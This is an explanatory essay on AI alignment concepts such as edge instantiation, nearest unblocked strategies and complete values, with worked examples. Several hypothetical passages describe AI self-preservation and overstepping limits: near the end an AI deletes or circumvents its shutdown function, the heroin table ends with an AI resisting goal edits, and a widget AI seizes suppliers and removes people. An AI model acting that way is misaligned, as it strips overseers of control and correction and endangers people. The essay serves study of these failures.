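# Edge instantiation, nearest unblocked strategies and whether a world-optimizer needs complete values

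## World-optimizers, task-limited systems and complete values

Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy are terms from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Both describe what happens when a powerful search optimizes a goal that leaves something out. The option that scores highest tends to be an extreme case that nobody had in mind (edge instantiation). When the makers forbid that option, the search tends to settle on the most similar one that the prohibition does not cover (the nearest unblocked strategy). Some alignment researchers, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that an AI system that optimizes the whole world needs a goal that includes everything people value, while a system that never searches extreme options needs far less.

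### The burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gives the standard example, in which someone in a wheelchair has an elderly mother inside a burning building. This person owns an Outcome Pump, a fictional device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so that only futures without a reset ever happen. The user can also grade outcomes by giving each one its own probability of triggering a reset. If an outcome has ordinary probability *p* and reset probability *r*, it happens with probability proportional to *p*(1 − *r*). For a fair coin, a reset probability of 99% on heads and 1% on tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of tails. With a machine that pays out money, reset probabilities of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100 multiply the odds of $100 over $10 by ten. The user doesn't need to know how large a payout is possible. The device drives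 events towards high-scoring outcomes without thinking or wanting anything.

Because the pump does not take instructions in English, the user picks out the mother's body from a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body away from the centre at great speed. The pump also has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it. Yudkowsky then supposes that the user had ruled out explosions by penalizing futures in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In that version, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

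The wish sounds safe because people don't consider plans they rate as terrible, such as blowing up the building, and so don't think to exclude them. The user wanted the mother to live but entered a distance instead. The user also wanted more than her survival. A rescue that leaves her with severe burns is worse than one that doesn't, and a rescue in which the family dog dies is worse than one in which it survives, but much better than no rescue. Yudkowsky also asks how to weigh her rescue against a convicted murderer's life or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

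Yudkowsky sorts genies, meaning anything that grants wishes, into three kinds. Some share their user's standards so fully that it is safe to ask them to "do what I should wish for". With others, such as the Outcome Pump, every wish is dangerous. The rest have little power or intelligence. He spends no time on these weak genies, but half of the later argument depends on them. Suppose a genie can only guide people along corridors. Then "increase her distance from the centre" gets the mother out by a staircase, and it does not matter that the instruction omits her life, her health and the dog, because the genie has no option that would sacrifice them.

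Weakness is only one way to get that result. A genie might have the power to explode the gas main but be designed never to look for plans of that kind. The 2007 list omits systems that are both powerful and restrained, which later proposals for limited optimization try to build.

### What a system searches and where it stops

An optimizer is a system that searches a set of options for those that score high on some objective. The Outcome Pump is an optimizer, though it has no mind. The option space of a search is the set of all plans or outcomes it can reach. For the pump, this is every future that physics allows, except those so improbable that the machine would break down first. A stronger pump has a larger option space, and Yudkowsky notes that it could move the mother even farther from the building with a nuclear weapon, or by throwing her out of the Solar System. The objective that a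 system actually optimizes is a proxy when it differs from what the makers value, as the mother's distance from the building does here.

Optimizers also differ in how far their goals extend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, from a sovereign, which has an "open-ended mandate" to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives in the world. (Bostrom's category of genie is narrower than Yudkowsky's, which also covers the Outcome Pump.) According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, Bostrom saw little difference between genies and sovereigns because each could more or less emulate the other. The guide adds that an AI working in an office on its own initiative would also count as a sovereign.

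A world-optimizer acts on the world at large, with no limit on scope, duration or effort. The office worker is not a world-optimizer if it stops when the accounts balance. A task-limited system has goals that it can finish with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time. The idea comes from *Task-directed AGI* (artificial general intelligence), an article on Arbital, a wiki that Yudkowsky used for much of his writing on alignment.

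A goal that looks like a limited task can still call for unlimited effort, just as "make as many paperclips as possible" does. *Task goal*, from the same body of writing, illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick of Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Suppose the broomstick must fill a cauldron by 1 p.m., and its objective is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not. Although the score cannot exceed 1, the broomstick maximizes expected score, and it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. If it puts the probability at 0.99 after the first filling, another bucket might raise this to 0.991, and a further one to 0.9911 (the figures are only for illustration). Because each bucket slightly increases its expected score, the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

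The repair is to set a threshold, for example by telling the system to carry out some plan that gets the cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability. Once a plan meets the threshold, the system has nothing more to gain. But a plan that floods the workshop also meets it. A bounded goal therefore lets a system stop early without making it choose decent means, so the case for task-limited systems cannot rest on the goal alone.

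Arbital gives several reasons to expect a task-limited system to be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Describing "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients is hard, but the description may be much simpler than one of everything people value. Arbital estimates that the problem would still only go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

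Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the last of these reasons in the comments on the article. He saw little hope of making a machine obey an instruction like "do no harm" unless it could predict what its user would regard as harm, and a machine that predicts this well has less need for human orders. Yudkowsky replied that a cruder instruction would mostly suffice: avoid needless effects of every kind, and report the large ones for checking. A machine under that instruction could make a burrito without any view on how machine-made burritos will change society. It would also avoid many harmless things, a drawback he accepted. He put the probability that a sovereign is much harder to build than such a genie at above 50%, which leaves considerable room for Christiano to be right. The checking could also fail because, as *Superintelligence 15* observes, a genie that does not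 know where it is wrong about its user's values will not know which of its plan's effects to point out.

### What it means for values to be complete

The strictest definition is in Arbital's *Total alignment*. A totally aligned agent can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, and therefore of any action or plan, as far as its knowledge allows. It captures every distinction that people make, or should make, between better and worse outcomes. It also correctly resolves every "reflectively consistent degree of freedom", a term for settings that a self-modifying system will not correct by itself. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* illustrates this with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill because he foresees the killings and objects to them now. A murderer would refuse the opposite pill on the same grounds. Both judge the change by their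 current goals, so further reflection will not correct a goal that starts out wrong.

An agent of this kind doesn't need simplified orders such as "keep your impact low", because it can work out which parts of a plan people would object to, however strange the plan is. According to Arbital, the agent's estimates are trustworthy only if it does not systematically underrate the chance of bad outcomes and its search does not pick out precisely the plans it has overrated.

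That definition conflates two requirements, coverage and exactness. An objective has complete values, or full coverage, if it includes everything people care about or would care about on reflection. How exact the weights must be is a separate question.

Designers can supply complete values either as a list that names each valued thing and its weight, or through a pointer, an instruction that refers to people's values wherever they are found. With a pointer such as "do what I should wish for", nobody has to write the values out. Coherent extrapolated volition, another idea of Yudkowsky's, is a more elaborate pointer that would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more. The wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this serves Fred's volition by handing him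 box B.

A pointer is short even when the thing it points to is very long. But the pointer itself must still specify things correctly, such as whose wishes count and what "knowing more" includes, and a mistake there affects every later judgment the system makes. A pointer may also leave some questions unsettled. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says that nearly everyone might agree, on reflection, about not being turned into paperclips and still disagree about pizza toppings. The article intends the proposal only for an autonomous superintelligence that its makers are confident they can align, and advises that the first AGI should probably be task-limited.

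### Why nobody can expect good values for free

The argument needs two assumptions. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the claim with a thought experiment. If aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would need to know how many paperclips a given policy yields and which policy yields a lot. Both are questions of fact, and a machine that simply prefers paperclips can answer them just as well.

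A moral realist may argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly worth pursuing and then pursue it. Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a system might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis does contradict the stronger view that knowledge of what is right must motivate every possible mind that has it.

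The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which minds people are likely to build. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to install. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, made a more practical claim, arguing that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. If orthogonality were false, and intelligence did bring good goals with it, a capable enough system would correct its own proxy goal. Complete values might still be necessary, but nobody would have to supply them.

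The second assumption is that what people value has no short description. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things people seem to value for their own sake, among them life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The entries do not appear to reduce to one another. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so a weak happiness maximizer might promote freedom. A powerful one would find that brains held at maximum happiness score better, and would drop freedom altogether.

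Yudkowsky's general argument is that most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. He puts the share that would fit into 990 bytes at fewer than 1 in 1,024, though it is actually below one in 2⁷⁹, because ten bytes are 80 bits. This argument applies to random strings. Human values are not a random string, and something that isn't random can be very compact, as the laws of physics turned out to be. Frankena's list is better evidence, together with the poor record of attempts to reduce it, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure. Yudkowsky calls the list an intuition pump and concedes that the thesis cannot be definitively established without a settled account of what value is.

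He contrasts value with factual reasoning, which has a simple core, roughly a preference for simpler hypotheses and for those that fit the evidence, so a mind that evolved to find fruit trees could go on to discover general relativity. If value has no such core, a system trained to behave well in some situations may become more capable everywhere without behaving better in new ones. If value did have a short description, the system's makers could write it down, and a benevolent world-optimizer would be scarcely harder to specify than one that makes diamonds. The thesis allows for pointers to values. It rules out only a "simple and non-meta solution", meaning a short statement of the values themselves that requires no further study of people. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying that the 2007 essay was also about this claim, in reply to critics who had read the essay as a prediction about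 what machines could understand.

### Two separate claims

The argument from edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies has two conclusions. The necessity claim is that a world-optimizer is safe only if it has complete values. The irrelevance claim is that complete values hardly matter for systems that do not search extreme options.

The necessity claim and the irrelevance claim could each be true without the other. Suppose a world-optimizer could be safe with only part of what people value in its objective, perhaps because that part included a strong enough preference for leaving people in charge. The necessity claim would then be false, but a system that only guides people down staircases would be no more likely to need complete values. Or suppose Christiano is right and even modest tasks require a good grasp of what users regard as harm. The irrelevance claim would then be doubtful,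 since a system that considers only ordinary plans can still choose one that kills the dog, but a world-optimizer might still need complete values.

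## Edge instantiation, or why the highest-scoring option tends to be extreme

Both claims depend on where the highest-scoring option in a search tends to lie. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* proposes that most utility functions (rules that score every outcome) that people might write down or teach to a machine have their maximum at an edge of the solution space, at what looks to people like a "weird extreme". The option found there may be a very unnatural instance of what the makers had in mind, or not an instance of it at all. The article offers this as a hypothesis about advanced AI systems. It adds that most simple repairs will leave the problem in place, but does not claim that the problem is unsolvable.

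### Why the smiling faces shrink

The usual example comes from an argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who suggested in 2001 that AI systems could learn to recognize human happiness and take it as their goal. Experts on human behaviour would train the recognizer to detect happiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Hibbard's mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy this goal. Yudkowsky added that the system would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. In later versions of the example, molecular smiley faces fill the galaxy instead.

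The system in this story need not be malicious. Suppose it has a tonne of matter and scores one point for each smiling face. At a kilogram per face it can make a thousand faces, at a gram a million, and at a microgram a trillion. Size does not affect the score directly, but the matter is limited, so the system can make more faces by making each one smaller. It stops shrinking them only when it reaches the smallest object that still counts as a smiling face. Living people score badly because each face comes with a body that takes up matter and needs feeding.

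Hibbard thought the example absurd. In his *Reply to AIRisk*, he objected that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) also quotes him as replying that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build a recognizer that reads faces better than people do and will not be fooled by molecular pictures.

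Hibbard is right that a recognizer can learn this distinction, but a system can tell two things apart and still reward both unless someone thinks to train it not to. If the recognizer accepts only life-sized human faces, the feelings behind those faces can still vary. In Bostrom's version of the example, the AI paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. Hibbard's goal also included voices and body language, which would make this harder. His real disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how a recognizer would treat the strangest input that a strong search can find, and good results on ordinary photographs are weak evidence about that.

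### Goods that draw on one budget

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, stated the general rule in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he wrote, they may find the result highly undesirable. Lanier had focused instead on the ability to do physical harm, arguing that this is what makes a killer drone dangerous and that it hardly matters whether an algorithm or a gang of teenagers directs it.

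A system that maximizes one good has a reason to reduce another that its objective omits when both draw on the same matter, energy, land or time. Every unit that goes to the omitted good could have raised the score instead. If the two goods had separate supplies, the system would have no reason to touch the omitted one. Arbital illustrates this with a universe that contains as many paperclips as possible, and therefore no humans, and with a system that makes people as safe as possible by reducing their freedom to zero.

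A linear score shows why the best option can be extreme. Suppose a system has 100 units to divide between *x* and *y*, and scores 3 points for each unit of *x* and 2 for each unit of *y*. Moving one unit from *y* to *x* gains one point whether the split is 50–50 or 99–1, so the system stops only when *y* reaches zero.

The same reasoning works with any number of variables. Linear constraints enclose a region with flat sides and corners. A linear score rises at a constant rate in some direction (or is the same everywhere), so the search can follow that direction until it hits a side, then move along the side until it hits another, and so on to a corner. Several options may tie for the best score, but if the region is bounded, at least one of them is a corner. An objective that omits *y* gives it a weight of zero, and as long as *x* and *y* compete for the same units, the highest-scoring corner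 has no *y*.

Putting everything into one good hurts people because their real preferences are rarely linear. Suppose 100 units are divided between a good *a*, which the score measures, and a good *b*, which it leaves out, and the true value of a split is the square root of *ab*. People then want some of each, and a split that gives everything to one good is worth nothing to them.

| Units of *a* (the score) | Units of *b* | True value |
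|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the world starts at *a* = 10, a weak optimizer that can only raise *a* to 50 does a lot of good. One that raises *a* to 90 leaves people exactly as well off as at the start. Going from 90 to 100 destroys all the remaining true value, and the last unit alone destroys nearly 10 points of it while raising the score by only 1.

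Tests on a weak system can therefore mislead its makers. While the system can't get past 50, the score and the true value rise together, so more optimization looks like an improvement. Arbital describes the same pattern for smiles. A system with few options can get smiles only by making people happy, so it seems to be working well. Only when it becomes more capable can it make the molecular faces instead.

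### Ambiguity, surprise and perverse instantiation

Arbital's claim is stronger than the claim that unclear instructions sometimes lead to strange results, because a maximizing search picks the highest-scoring option, not a random one. "Smile", for example, covers many things, and a listener who picked one at random would only sometimes pick a strange one.

In the 100-unit example, if a system chooses a split at random, with every value of *a* from 0 to 100 equally likely, the true value averages about 39. If it instead draws several splits at random and keeps the one with the most *a*, the average falls to about 25 with ten draws, about 9 with a hundred, and about 3 with a thousand. An ambiguous instruction does moderate harm on average, however powerful the system is, whereas a search for the highest score does more harm as it examines more options (in this example, once it examines more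 than two).

Edge instantiation also differs from an unforeseen maximum, though the two often occur together. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* defines the latter by comparing two sets of policies. The programmers consider one set, find that policy π₁ scores highest in it, and judge that π₁ would be good for people. The AI searches another set, which contains both π₁ and a policy π₀ that the programmers never considered. If π₀ scores higher than π₁ but does much less good, or does harm, the system will not do what the programmers expected.

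The article's example comes from a talk that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data, meaning how much more briefly it can describe what it has observed than it could before. Science brings such gains because a new law can summarize many observations, and Schmidhuber thought art does too. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. Encrypted data look random, so the AI cannot compress them until it has the key. The whole stream then shrinks to almost nothing, and the AI makes an enormous gain without learning anything about the world.

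Arbital treats edge instantiation as a special case of unforeseen maximum, and that as a special case of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. The nesting isn't quite exact, because whether a maximum is unforeseen depends on what the programmers thought of, while edge instantiation concerns where the maximum lies. Programmers who have read about molecular smiley faces, for example, can foresee that this extreme option would score highest and still fail to write a goal that excludes it.

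A perverse instantiation, in Bostrom's sense, satisfies the criteria of a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide from the same reading group as the one on genies and sovereigns, gives Bostrom's explanation of how this can happen even when a superintelligent system knows what the programmers meant. If its goal is to make people smile, for example, doing what the programmers meant is not part of that goal.

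Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, finds this definition too vague to use. He argues that someone who asks for a sandwich without mentioning that they are vegetarian cannot accuse the person who brings them ham and cheese of violating their intentions. He thinks the same of programmers who leave things out of a goal. Even a perfectly clear goal leaves a difficulty, because people use AI to find solutions they don't already know, and they can hardly intend a particular solution before it is found. Wolf-Brenner's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play that move at one in 10,000. Its designers wanted it to win but had never thought of the move, so on a strict reading of Bostrom's definition it was a perverse instantiation.

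This objection counts for much less against edge instantiation. In the 100-unit example, *b* falls to zero whatever anybody intended and whoever is to blame. The example also explains why move 37 was harmless. People wanted only a win by the rules from AlphaGo's moves, and a stone on the board uses up nothing else they value. A strange option can still be good if the score includes everything the option affects. Some vagueness remains, since "weird" is a human judgment in Arbital's definition too.

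### Scores that peak early

Russell's qualifier "often" matters because some incomplete objectives are highest at a moderate value. If the score in the 100-unit example is *a* − *a*²/100 instead of *a*, each further unit of *a* adds less than the one before. The score peaks at 25 when *a* = 50 and falls to zero at *a* = 100, so even a perfect optimizer chooses 50. That leaves 50 units for *b* and makes the true value as high as it can be, even though the objective still omits *b*.

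The score's peak matches the best split exactly only by luck. With *a* − *a*²/160, the peak is at *a* = 80 and the true value is 40, which is worse but tolerable. With *a* − *a*²/200, the peak is at *a* = 100 and *b* is zero again. Diminishing returns therefore protect the omitted good only if the score stops rising before the resources run out. A score equal to the square root of *a* also has diminishing returns, but it never stops rising, so its maximum is at the same corner as before.

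Stuart Armstrong made a similar point, agreeing that Russell's statement is probably true when the system must push the variables in its objective to unusual values. An AI that makes as many widgets as possible gains from controlling more of the world, and so does one that has to make 10,000 when the normal output is far lower. But if the goal is 15 widgets, or between 20 and 30, the AI might simply run the factory as usual, because normal operation already produces that many.

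Armstrong then showed how the problem can come back. Let *v* be the number of widgets, and let the AI's utility be −(*v* − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. Output varies for reasons the AI does not fully control. The expected utility of a policy is then

E[−(*v* − 15)²] = −Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

where E[*v*] is the average output and Var(*v*) is its variance, a measure of how widely output spreads around that average. The AI can bring the last term to zero by ordinary competent work. What remains is the variance, and less of it is always better. So the AI does have a variable to push to an extreme after all. In practice it might build spare capacity, take over its suppliers and remove any people who could interfere. The square is not essential to the argument, because any score that peaks at 15 and falls off smoothly on both sides penalizes spread near the peak. The broomstick that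 keeps pouring water to become surer of a full cauldron has the same problem.

Uncertainty can undo the good result of the 100-unit example in the same way. Suppose the output of *a* averages 50 with a variance of 100, and spending *c* units on guards and spare parts cuts the variance to 100/(1 + *c*). Without that spending, the score *a* − *a*²/100 has an expected value of 24, one point below its peak. The first 9 units recover 0.9 of the missing point and the next 40 recover another 0.08. Each further unit recovers less, but always something, while units left to *b* add nothing to the score. The optimum therefore puts very nearly 50 units into *a*, the rest into reducing its variance, and none into *b*. People lose everything for a gain of less than one point on a score of about 25. If ten units of equipment removed all the variation instead, *b* would keep 40 units and the true value would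 be about 45.

These gains are small, which limits Armstrong's argument. Suppose an ordinary policy in the widget factory gives an average output of 15 with a standard deviation of 2, so its expected utility is −4. Seizing the whole supply chain would cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and raise the expected utility to −0.01. But if the attempt fails and people shut the factory down, output is zero and the utility is −225. The attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 1.8%. A modest target therefore protects people only if the AI has a large enough chance of losing a struggle for control, or if something in its objective counts against the attempt.

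### Whether uncertainty would make an advanced system cautious

The LessWrong essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. Its author argues that Russell's extremes are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly. Even a very intelligent paperclip maximizer would be ignorant of a great deal. Undiscovered physics might make its plan a poor one, or distant rivals might notice the energy it uses and destroy it. It would therefore avoid irreversible steps, concentrate at first on learning and staying safe, and make paperclips only from resources it was certain it could spare.

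The author concedes that this probably does not improve humanity's chances of survival. A system that wanted to keep its options open could store human DNA and treat extinction as reversible. It would also start covering the universe with paperclips once it had learned enough. A system only slightly more intelligent than people might not see the case for caution.

Commenters replied that learning takes resources. An AI worried about distant parts of the universe has a reason to build a telescope larger than any on Earth and to make sure that nobody switches it off. It could take control of the planet without killing anyone, while using less visible power than humanity does now, and then take its time deciding whether killing people would be a mistake. One commenter added that you can justify any behaviour by imagining a watcher who punishes every alternative, so the argument from unknown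 rivals needs some limit. Another complained that the author had not considered whether the value of information would itself push the system to extremes.

Replying to that last complaint, the author said he had looked for Russell's claim in a convex optimization textbook and hadn't found it. He was willing to assume it holds in classical optimization, where the solver can set each variable to any allowed value at any time. (The score that peaks at 50 is a counterexample even there.) But he argued that an agent in the real world cannot return from some states, such as the Earth having fallen into a black hole. Such an agent does better to build a model of its surroundings from a few safe trials, and he suspected that irreversible states are more common at extreme values. He called this part of the argument "handwavy" and offered no formal result.

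The point about irreversibility is sound, and it gives a reason to expect fewer reckless experiments than the simplest paperclip stories suggest. It gives less reason to expect the system to protect goods that its objective omits. The system in the essay is unsure how to get the most paperclips, but it is certain that this is its goal. It protects whatever might be useful for making paperclips later, and it protects people's freedom or happiness only where doing so is useful for that too. In the 100-unit example, such a system might hold *a* at 50 for a long time while it investigates, and then go to 100.

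### When to expect extremes

An extreme option harms people only if two conditions hold. The objective must leave out something they value, or give it too little weight to stop the system from sacrificing it. Sacrificing it must also raise the score, usually because it uses the same resources as the measured good. If the measured good depends on the neglected one, the system will preserve both until it finds a substitute for the neglected one. For example, it will make people happy as long as that is the only way to get smiles.

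The score must also keep rising until the resources run out. This may happen because more of the measured good is always better, or because a system with a modest target can always become slightly more certain of meeting it. A penalty inside the objective can stop the rise earlier if it exceeds the remaining gain, so a very small penalty is enough when that gain is only a hundredth of a point. Finally, the search has to reach the extreme options and select among them by score. In the 100-unit example, a search that can't get past *a* = 50 does no damage, even though its objective is as incomplete as the one used by the search that ends at 100.

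A world-optimizer is likely to meet most of these conditions. Nearly everything people care about takes up matter, energy or space that the optimizer could use for something else, and by definition it has no limit on its effort. Whether it drives some omitted good to an extreme depends mainly on what its objective leaves out and how its makers respond when they notice a bad option ranked near the top.

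## Nearest unblocked strategy, or what happens when bad options are forbidden one by one

When programmers find a bad plan at the top of a system's ranking, the obvious response is a patch, which is a prohibition or penalty that excludes one bad option somebody has observed or foreseen. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that the system will often move to a very similar plan that the patch doesn't cover.

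### From heroin to the brain's own opiates

Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. While it is weak, it pursues this goal by organizing files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power. As it learns more about the world, giving people heroin becomes one of its options. The programmers notice the plan before the AI acts on it, and subtract 100 units of utility from any event in which the AI administers heroin. The table shows what happens next as the AI becomes more capable.

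| The AI's best plan | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Every drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a new happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone forcing happiness drugs on people, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
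| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies | Nothing, because the programmers can no longer edit the AI |

After the penalty on persuasion, the AI goes back to the landladies' garbage and all seems well. It finds the last plan only once it is capable enough to resist changes to its goal.

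The story generously assumes that the programmers see each plan in time and that, until the end, the AI neither deceives them nor stops them from editing it. Arbital concedes that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users and accepting their changes, but advises against relying on that.

In Arbital's notation, the AI has an objective *U*₁, and its best available plan is *X*₁. The programmers dislike *X*₁, so they add a penalty *P*₁ to form a new objective, *U*₂. The best plan then available under *U*₂ looks acceptable. Later the option space grows, and the best plan under *U*₂ becomes *X*₂, which resembles *X*₁ but differs just enough to escape *P*₁. The programmers devise *P*₂, and the cycle repeats.

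A larger penalty doesn't break the cycle. Suppose heroin scores 1,000, cocaine 990 and jokes 50. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its score to 900 and makes cocaine the best plan, and a penalty of a million has the same result. If the AI had no access to cocaine, heroin at 900 would still beat jokes, so the AI would choose heroin despite the penalty. A big enough penalty prevents that, but it has no effect on plans it doesn't cover.

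The word "nearest" is slightly misleading, because *X*′ is close to *X* in the respects that count towards the objective but may be very different in others. An advertising campaign isn't much like an injection, and altering a brain need not involve a drug, but these plans share the feature that earns the score, a brain in a state of intense pleasure. The prediction also assumes that plans similar to *X* score nearly as well as *X*, which is common but not certain. If *X* were the combination of a safe, the most similar combinations would not open it, and forbidding *X* would send the search to an entirely different plan.

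### Why tic-tac-toe and chess escape

According to Arbital, the pattern should arise only when a system searches for whatever meets some criterion, as an agent does when it chooses actions for their consequences. If the AI picks heroin because heroin leads to happiness, anything else that leads to happiness can replace it. A dispenser that hands out the same pill every morning has no such criterion, so it stops when somebody removes the pills.

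The domain must also be rich, meaning that *X* has too many relevant neighbours for anyone to be sure of describing them all correctly. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich. If a program must never play in the centre, only eight other squares remain, and anyone can check that none of them is equivalent, since the centre lies on four winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two. Nobody can check every chemical or trick that might have much the same effect as heroin.

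Chess is a rich domain, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win. If its programmers forbid its best move, it plays the next best, which may well be similar. The substitute is harmless, as AlphaGo's move 37 was, because the programmers only want the program to win. Arbital adds that a very poor chess program could show the pattern anyway. If it kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, forbidding this might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

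No one has a definition of a good life as exact as the definition of checkmate. Arbital compares the problem to the word "poisonous". It is a single word, but the set of molecules that poison people has a very complicated shape, and the word reduces all of it to one scale from harmless to deadly. "Low-value" may work the same way. People feel that "make us happy, but not in some weird, worthless way" is a simple instruction, and that a system that keeps finding new weird ways is being perverse. The instruction would indeed work if the system's concept of "worthless" covered everything that really is worthless. But such a system would already have complete values, and its programmers would have no need of patches. (Christiano, commenting on the article, largely agreed and took it as a reason not to build systems that maximize an explicit goal.)

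### Problems that come back

A problem is patch-resistant if it reappears in a new form after each simple fix. The happiness AI's problem is patch-resistant because what its programmers want has no short description. If they rule out drugs and changes to the brain by requiring that happiness come from events that naturally cause it, the AI might put everyone into a convincing simulation of such events. Each patch gives the AI one more fact about what people want, but a great many are still missing.

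A problem can also be patch-resistant because many routes serve the same instrumental aim, which is something the AI pursues because it helps with its other goals. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function into an AI's code. Once the AI can modify itself, it deletes the function, because it achieves less of its goal when it is off. The programmers then subtract a million points if the AI deletes or disables the function, so it writes another function that restarts it after the shutdown is complete. When they penalize running after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to pursue the goal while it is switched off.

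The shutdown sequence hardly depends on the AI's goal. An AI that made paperclips and one that cured diseases would both have a reason to keep running. If the programmers could remove that reason, an AI would gain nothing from any way of avoiding shutdown, including ways they had never thought of. The happiness AI has no single unwanted aim that they could remove. It lacks most of the information about what people value, and somebody has to supply it or give the AI a way to find it.

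A compact solution can exist even when a long run of patches has failed. When AI researchers tried to express everyday reasoning in formal logic, they had trouble even with a burglar alarm. The alarm is evidence of a burglar, but weaker evidence if there has just been an earthquake, since earthquakes also set it off. Researchers devised increasingly intricate rules to handle such exceptions. Causal models later made the rules unnecessary by representing the burglar and the earthquake as separate causes of the alarm, so that the right inferences follow from one small set of probabilities. The shutdown problem may also have a compact solution. For human values, the complexity thesis implies that the only compact solution is a pointer to the values themselves.

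### A thousand plans

A ban can be accurate and still not stop a maximizer from using a bad method. Suppose a system can choose from 1,000 plans, of which 200 are variants of one bad method and outscore all the others. The programmers' ban catches 95% of the variants and no good plans. This leaves 810 plans, 10 of them bad. A system that chooses at random now picks a bad plan about 1.2% of the time, compared with 20% before the ban. A maximizer picked a bad plan every time before the ban and still does, because the 10 that remain outscore all 800 good plans.

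Systems between these extremes get some of the benefit. If a system draws ten of the allowed plans at random and keeps the best, it ends up with a bad plan about 12% of the time. With a hundred draws, the figure rises above 70%.

The programmers can keep forbidding whichever plan the maximizer chooses until all 10 remaining bad plans are gone. The maximizer then picks a good plan, and the ban looks complete. Now suppose the option space grows twentyfold, to 20,000 plans in the same proportions. Of the 19,000 new plans, 3,800 are variants of the bad method. If the original ban catches 95% of these as well, 190 get through, and the system has 16,190 plans to choose from. A random choice would be bad about 1.2% of the time, much as it was after the first ban, but the maximizer is certain to return to the bad method.

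The ban therefore has to become more accurate as the number of options grows. Suppose it misses each variant independently and with the same probability. To have an even chance of catching all 200 variants, that probability can be at most about 1 in 290. With 4,000 variants, it can be at most about 1 in 5,800. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a well-chosen rule catches whole families of variants together. The programmers could also accept a cruder rule that forbids all 4,000 variants along with half of the 16,000 good plans, which would still leave the maximizer 8,000 harmless plans. Arbital goes further and recommends listing the kinds of plan that a system may use instead of the kinds it may not.

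### Why patched systems pass their tests

Arbital's *Context disaster* formally states the pattern in the smiles example, where more options turn a helpful system into a harmful one. Let *V* measure what people truly value, with zero set at the outcome of never running the AI. The policy that scores highest on the AI's own objective *U* has an expected *V* above zero when the AI chooses from a narrow set of policies Π₁, but below zero when it chooses from a wider set Π₂, even though *U* stays the same. In the example, Π₁ is the original set of plans and Π₂ is the set of 20,000, with all the patches in force for both.

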